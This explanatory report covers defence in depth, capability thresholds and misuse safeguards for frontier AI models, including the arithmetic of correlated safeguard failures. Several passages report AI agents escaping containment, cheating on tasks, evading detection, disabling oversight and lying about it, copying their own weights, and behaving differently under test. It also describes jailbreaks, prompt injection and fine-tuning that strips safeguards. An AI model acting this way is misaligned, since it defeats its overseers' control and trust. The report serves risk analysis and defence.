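# Layered safeguards and capability thresholds for general-purpose AI models

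## What the two ideas are and which risks they address

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models rely on two linked ideas to manage severe risks. One is defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm. The other is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Most leading developers now set out both ideas in a published safety framework, and a few governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law.

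### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming, and companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these models. Over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide the report, which reviews the science.

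In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and then training it further to give the kind they prefer. The developer also trains it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters or web access. A model becomes an AI agent when it has tools that let it act on a computer and works with little human supervision.

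Developers release models in different ways. Some keep a model behind an app or a programming interface, where they can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who abuses it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, and users can remove their safeguards much more easily. Companies also run models internally, sometimes ones more capable than any they sell.

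Many of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous. The standard example is finding flaws in software. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The same list of flaws would help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. Bengio and colleagues give a starker example from chemistry, in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for reducing the toxicity of molecules so that it increased toxicity instead. Removing every ability with a harmful use would remove much of what customers pay for, so a good deal of the work on safeguards concerns who gets to use an ability, and for what.

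### Four severe risks

Safety frameworks concentrate on a short list of risks that could hurt very large numbers of people, and leave out many of the harms that people associate with AI, such as job losses or false answers. Bengio and colleagues tabulate twelve company frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons, eleven list cyberattack or malware, six list a model's own autonomy or loss of control, and six list automated AI research.

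**Chemical and biological weapons.** The concern is uplift, meaning how much a model raises someone's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Much of the difficulty in making a weapon lies in practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from textbooks. Yet in one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is less clear whether this ability would help someone make a weapon. Early uplift studies, which compared people using a model with people using only the internet, found small effects or none. A later Anthropic study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The early studies had few participants, and researchers test harmless procedures because weapons treaties and national security law keep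 them from testing real ones. Some experts point out that a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out a complex procedure.

**Cyberattack.** In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. A few months later Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, wrote that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, because such systems lost track during long sequences of steps. That judgement is now out of date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, report that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

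**A model's own unauthorised actions.** In September 2026 Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). No outside criminal directed these agents. Before 2026 the evidence came mostly from laboratories. For example, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and watched them disable a simulated oversight mechanism and then give false accounts of what they had done.

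The most extreme form of this risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system to have the necessary abilities, tend to use them in harmful ways, and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

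**Very fast automated AI research** is a less direct risk. If models take over much of the work of improving models, new abilities could appear faster than developers can test for them or build protections against them. Bengio and colleagues considered such an acceleration plausible by 2030. The work would happen inside companies, where filters on a public product give no protection, and it is unclear how many other safeguards exist there. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases.

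### Misuse, misalignment and theft

These risks can come about by three routes, and a safeguard that closes one may do nothing for another.

Misuse, the simplest of these risks, occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not authorise. It can result from a badly chosen goal. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that an answer was correct, but the answers did not become more correct. Misalignment can also occur when a model learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

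The third route is theft of the model weights. A thief who runs a stolen model on private machines escapes the developer's filters and account bans, and can train away the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply, to take years.

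The routes can overlap. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights. With real weights, this would be both misalignment and theft.

### How a threshold brings in safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Many company documents use the word "mitigation" instead. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, limiting what an agent may do on a computer, and locking the building that holds the weights. Safeguards can also exist outside the AI company, such as when a firm that makes synthetic DNA screens its orders for dangerous sequences.

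None of these is reliable alone, which is the argument for defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although each is imperfect. They also illustrate it with the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which the holes in the slices do not line up. They say the approach suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than the broad social effects of AI.

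Layers cost money and can get in the way of legitimate users, so a developer has to decide how many each model needs. Capability thresholds are meant to settle that question before a commercial launch is at stake. They are usually written as if-then commitments, promises to take specified actions once a specified condition holds. For example, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy biological weapons, then the developer must strengthen the security of the weights, restrict how people can use the model, and monitor that use in real time. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets its thresholds, the safeguards attached to them and the procedure for deciding.

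Companies put this mechanism into operation in 2025, but they added safeguards when they were unsure whether a model was still below a threshold, without needing proof that the model had reached it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not produce definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would produce such evidence, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, citing precaution. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an "early warning", an alert that the company's framework provides for chemical and biological risk.

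"Compulsory" needs a qualification too. Where no law applies, the obligation is one that the company has placed on itself and can rewrite.

### Origins and spread

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required safeguards to keep pace with scaling, which means building ever larger and more capable models. Other developers soon published their own frameworks. In May 2024, at an international summit in South Korea, 16 developers from several countries signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily promising to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risks throughout development and deployment.

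The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update of November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with a published framework, more than double the number at the start of that year. They include the largest American developers, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

China has followed a partly separate path. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. The consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research body, have written a risk management framework for frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the framework's second version to July 2026.

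### How strong the evidence is

Almost all of the most advanced models go through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks its own model and trains it to resist. Companies increasingly combine this training with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Safeguards are less consistent outside the leading developers. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

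Evidence that the practices prevent harm is much weaker than evidence that companies have adopted them. The most quoted number concerns prompt injection, an attack that slips malicious instructions into the material a model reads. According to Bengio and colleagues in the November update, developers' own figures showed that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half of the time against major new models, though the rate had been falling. This measures how well particular models resist one family of attacks, but not the chance that somebody will get past every layer around, for example, knowledge of pathogens. The update gives only a general warning about that risk, which is that attackers can defeat several layers together if they design an attack to break each layer in turn.

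There is less evidence about safety frameworks. Most are recent, and no standardised external audit checks whether companies follow them. Unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks seldom state an acceptable level of risk as a number, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a threshold is set at the right level. The tests used to check whether a model has reached a threshold may also be unreliable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues concluded in the update that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", and that there is significant disagreement about whether they suffice. In July 2026 Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, by then also co-chair of that panel, as saying that science cannot currently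 guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The closest thing to a track record is a study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The results were uneven, with companies doing best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing their model weights.

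## Why several safeguards can stop more than one

In *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the modern form of layered defence to the First World War. French and German forces dug deep networks of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line met another one behind it. Wellock then follows the idea to Hanford in Washington State, where the United States made plutonium during the Second World War.

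Engineers at Hanford feared that a reactor might release radiation explosively, so they set up "lines of defense", including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

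*How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) uses pumps to explain three principles behind the practice. Redundancy means more than one pump does the same job. Independence means the pumps have separate pipes and compartments. Diversity means they work differently, for instance one driven by an electric motor and another by steam. Redundancy achieves little without the other two, because ten identical pumps on one power cable all stop when the cable breaks.

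A reactor's layers also do different jobs. Some keep ordinary operation stable, while others cool the core after something has gone wrong, hold radioactivity inside the building, or protect people outside it. Engineers include the later layers in case their list of possible accidents is incomplete. The same thinking applies to deliberate attacks. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) describes nuclear security designs in which an attacker who breaks through one layer still has to get through the next.

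In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) made an early case for applying the idea to the most capable AI models. They argued that it is hard to identify everything a general-purpose model can do or every way people will use it, so developers should not rely on a single defence.

### The Swiss cheese model

The Swiss cheese picture comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. Each slice is a protection, each hole is a condition in which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aircraft, reports Reason's view that most significant human errors lie dormant, especially in systems with backups. A hole in a backup causes no visible problem until somebody needs the backup.

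Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update describes four layers of safeguards for AI: training, the filters and other measures in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist harm or recover from it.

The picture doesn't show how often the holes line up. That depends on how often each safeguard fails, and even more on whether the safeguards fail on the same occasions.

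### Independent safeguards

Suppose that a developer puts three safeguards between a user and a harmful answer, and that each one misses 10% of harmful attempts. An attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. (These round numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any real product.) If the misses are independent, then knowing that one safeguard has missed an attempt tells us nothing about whether the next one will. In that case we can multiply:

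0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Several weak safeguards can be more reliable in combination than one strong safeguard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion.

Multiplication also lets engineers calculate levels of reliability that they could never measure directly. Aviation regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and no laboratory can run a test that long. Downer explains that if tests show one component has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, the manufacturer can install two and square the number to get 0.00000001 without further testing. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the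 two components fail independently.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure happens when one problem defeats several safeguards at once. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both produced a number too large for them to handle. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

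AI safeguards can share weaknesses. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and trains a filter on the same examples, both may miss a kind of dangerous request that the examples leave out.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses have one shared cause. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts. But 2% of attempts now get past all three for the same reason, and only the other 8% of misses are independent. The share that gets through is about

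0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or 2%

This is some twenty times more than before, although no single safeguard has become any worse. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness barely helps:

| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Get through if misses are independent | Get through if a fifth of misses share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
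| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |

The shared cause lets at least 2% through, even if a developer with three such safeguards halves the independent misses of each. Halving the shared misses, while keeping each safeguard's total miss rate at 10%, would lower the figure to about 1.1%.

A less reliable safeguard can sometimes be the better choice. Suppose the developer replaces the third safeguard with one that misses 30% of attempts but shares no weaknesses with the first two. The combination now lets through 0.0264 × 0.3, or about 0.8%, of attempts. Dung and Mai argue that, for the same reason, research on techniques that fail in unusual ways often deserves priority over research on more reliable techniques that fail in the usual ones.

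A correlation coefficient, written ρ, gives a more general way to describe the overlap between two safeguards. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same attempts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each safeguard misses an attempt. The chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the probability that both safeguards miss an attempt if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much the misses occur together. For two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, 2.8% of attempts get through instead of 1%. If it is 1, the full 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard. The correlation can also be negative, when one safeguard tends to be strong where the other is weak. At a correlation of about −0.11, these two safeguards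 would never miss the same attempt.

### Repeated attempts

People who want to misuse a model can usually try more than once. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%

A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak protection if attackers can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues reported that about half of prompt-injection attacks succeeded within ten tries, which would correspond to roughly 7% per try on the same assumptions.

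The developer can make attempts costly by closing accounts. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds, and c the chance that a failed try leads the developer to close the account. The chance that an account's owner succeeds before losing it is

s / (s + (1−s)c)

With s at 0.1% and c at 5%, this comes to about 2%. An account now lasts about twenty tries on average, so an attacker needs around fifty accounts to get back to a 63% chance. Closing accounts is much less effective when the safeguards share a weakness. If 2% of tries get through, the chance of success per account rises to about 30%, and the attacker needs only three accounts for roughly the same odds.

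These formulas assume that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of real attackers. Someone who repeats a failed request word for word will probably fail again, while someone who learns from each failure improves. Researchers have defeated layered AI defences in stages. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of test attempts may therefore understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

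### The cost to harmless users

Safeguards also make mistakes in the other direction. If each of three safeguards blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, and those mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − 0.995³ = 0.0149, or about 1.5%

Three safeguards that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests will together refuse about 15,000 in every million if their mistakes don't overlap, but only 5,000 if they all block the same requests. A developer would therefore like its safeguards to miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests. This is hard to arrange, because safeguards that work differently will probably differ both in the attacks they miss and in the harmless requests they block.

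The rule for combining the safeguards' results matters more here than the number of safeguards. If the developer instead blocked a request only when at least two of the three safeguards flagged it, wrongful refusals would fall to about 75 in a million, but 2.8% of harmful attempts would get through even if the misses were independent.

### Evidence from independently written programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, which researchers proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers have also used pairs of programs in safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control parts of its wings, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

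The method depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

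Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs overlapped far more. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have been expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59.

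Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, testing each version separately improves it but makes the versions' remaining failures more alike.

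The experiment was limited in that it used students, one small problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may work less well than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which reports a later experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification.

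### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They had no failures to count, so they reasoned through seven techniques and seven conditions that might make those techniques fail.

Three of the techniques turned out to share five of the seven weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if

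- abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps;
- a model learns early in its training to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai say the overlap occurs because all three techniques adjust the same kind of model through the same sequence of training steps. The three techniques are also the cheapest of the seven to use.

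The last weakness on the list affects all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

Dung and Mai see more immediate promise in combining two other techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then alter it. Most conditions that threaten one technique do not threaten the other. However, they knew of no highly capable general model that had been trained using debate.

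This analysis gives reasons to expect a positive correlation but cannot show how large it is. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and uncertain. They left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they expect to add a different kind of protection because these can limit harm even when training has failed. A developer that combines training with outside monitoring may therefore have less overlap among its safeguards than the comparison of training methods suggests.

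### The objections of Perrow and Sagan

So far an extra safeguard has at worst been useless. Two social scientists argued that it can make a system more dangerous.

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He held that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. Extra safeguards add parts and connections, so they can create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature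 broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how a backup can do harm. The aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Moving from two engines to four cuts the chance that all of them fail from 1% to 0.01%. But it also doubles the number of engines that might explode, so the total chance of disaster rises from about 2.8% to about 3.9%.

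Backups can also hide faults. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised a rudder control on the Boeing 737 that had a main part and a reserve. The system rarely used the reserve, so the reserve could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods.

Scott Sagan applied this kind of argument to people. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Any new guard might be working for terrorists, and one insider could defeat the whole force. Guards might also put in less effort because they expected others to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. Finally, people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

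The space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard example of this last effect. NASA knew that the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were a problem, but it decided to launch in cold weather partly because each O-ring had a second one behind it. Both seals failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes a similar pattern at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC let the plant keep running with two known safety problems, in part because it expected other protections to hold, which would have been sound reasoning for either problem alone.

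Complacency has to be severe before it cancels the whole benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of attempts, and adding a second makes staff careless about both. If their misses are independent, the pair does worse than the original safeguard alone only if each misses more than about 32%. If a fifth of their misses share a cause, that limit falls to about 27%. Smaller lapses still reduce the benefit, and nobody will notice if staff keep quoting the old miss rates.

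### Replies to the objections

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that Sagan had found real effects but doubted they were as strong as his examples implied. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every member's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead had each additional guard multiply every member's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then did much better and never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there over a wide range of sizes.

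Adding guards can also help in ways Sagan left out. A larger force can make guards more confident of winning, and so more likely to fight than to run away. It can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which limits what a single insider can do. Since theory alone could not settle whether more guards improve security, Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Insiders alone were enough to make the system backfire, because managers responded to falling security by hiring more guards, which gave terrorists more opportunities to infiltrate the force. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation is based on assumed relationships rather than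 records of real guard forces, but in it, as in the arithmetic, the common cause is the main danger.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agreed with Perrow about redundancy but rejected his pessimism. They thought he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The closest equivalent for an AI model may be removing dangerous material from its training data, which leaves less for later safeguards to catch.

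Another approach is to make the safeguards deliberately different. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for failures their components share and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to produce diversity. Designers can also give each component different information. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a condition that causes an error in one instrument may not affect the others. Similarly, one AI safeguard might check the text of a request while another checks the account's behavior over several weeks.

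Different designs reduce the overlap but don't remove it. According to Downer, experiments suggest that backups with different designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if they failed independently. Designers with similar training tend to reach similar solutions, and they share ideas about which conditions are normal. If every engine on an aircraft can withstand a bird of up to four pounds, a twenty-pound swan threatens all of them, even if their internal designs differ.

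### Testing the layers separately and together

A developer can measure how much its safeguards' failures overlap by testing them separately and together. Separate tests show whether each safeguard works, since a strong one can hide a broken one in a combined test. Combined tests show how often the safeguards miss the same attempt. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts on their own and the pair misses 3%, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.22. Multiplying the separate miss rates would give 1%, understating the risk by a factor of three.

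Very low failure rates are much harder to confirm. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attempts get through, testers need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. To confirm a rate below one in ten billion, the figure in Dung and Mai's example, they would need about 30 billion. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At the failure rates such software must achieve, no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

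The testers also have to think like attackers. Bunn points out that intelligent attackers may find a strategy that a security system's designers never considered, and that organisations therefore use "red teams" to simulate attacks. The Belfer Center's *Why Security Fails* argues that proper vulnerability assessments are largely missing from nuclear security, and especially from layered security. Facilities often carry out audits and checklist surveys instead, which people frequently confuse with an assessment of how an attacker could get in.

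## The safeguards against misuse of a released model

Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks a chat model how to produce a dangerous virus. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer has several chances to prevent harm. It can keep the relevant biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse, check the request and the answer with separate software, and reserve detailed help for users it has vetted. If those measures fail, it can still find the conversation in its records, close the account and warn others.

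### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. Before training, the developer searches the data for documents that teach dangerous biology and removes them. A model trained without these documents can provide less dangerous information, however a user phrases the request.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by commercial standards. They compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. A gentler version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into categories,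 and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training required.

The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The standard multiple-choice set was a poor test because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that a model could guess. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

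The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material. Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which developers apply after training to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Its protection faded quickly, even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

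Filtering does much less when someone gives the model the missing information. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking protected against this, so the two safeguards have different weaknesses, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The person asking about the virus would therefore get little from a filtered model alone, and more from one with web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could also use the search tool without the model.

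Evidence from other experiments is mixed on how far these results carry over. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their method worked better on larger models, and in the largest it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation.

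Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found filtering much less durable in models that work with protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data weakened the models on viruses and largely spared their other abilities. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and this took about $80 of computing for even the largest models.

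The attackers in the two durability experiments had similar budgets. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly 70 to 100 dollars if each chip rents for two or three dollars an hour. The difference in outcome is probably due more to the models and the data than to the money. Neither experiment shows what a well-funded attacker could do to a large general-purpose model.

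Filtering also removes knowledge that people want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines as well as weapons. It adds that a model may still piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents. It is hard to establish how much filtering companies do. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the big developers "don't really tell you anything," although OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its 2025 open-weight model.

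### Training the model to refuse

If the model has learned enough biology to answer, the next safeguard is its training to refuse. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good refusals in addition to using ratings. The model evaluates each request while generating its reply, so this safeguard needs no extra software and adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

Safety training is easy to get around. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying abilities in place, and fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this change. People who cannot fine-tune the model can look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Developers can train against each new jailbreak, but a model that has had too much of this training starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

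OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. These are the developer's own results, and they compare one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who ask the same question about a virus might therefore get different answers, depending on what their accounts had done before.

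### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Because refusal training fails often, several developers add separate classifiers to monitor the conversation, and Anthropic's are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how they were built from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated many examples of allowed and blocked content, which the researchers used to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The developer can cover a new danger by revising the list and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

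Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and people often confuse the results. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the methods reported got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required similar detail, the most successful participant got answers to six. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to impose on its customers.

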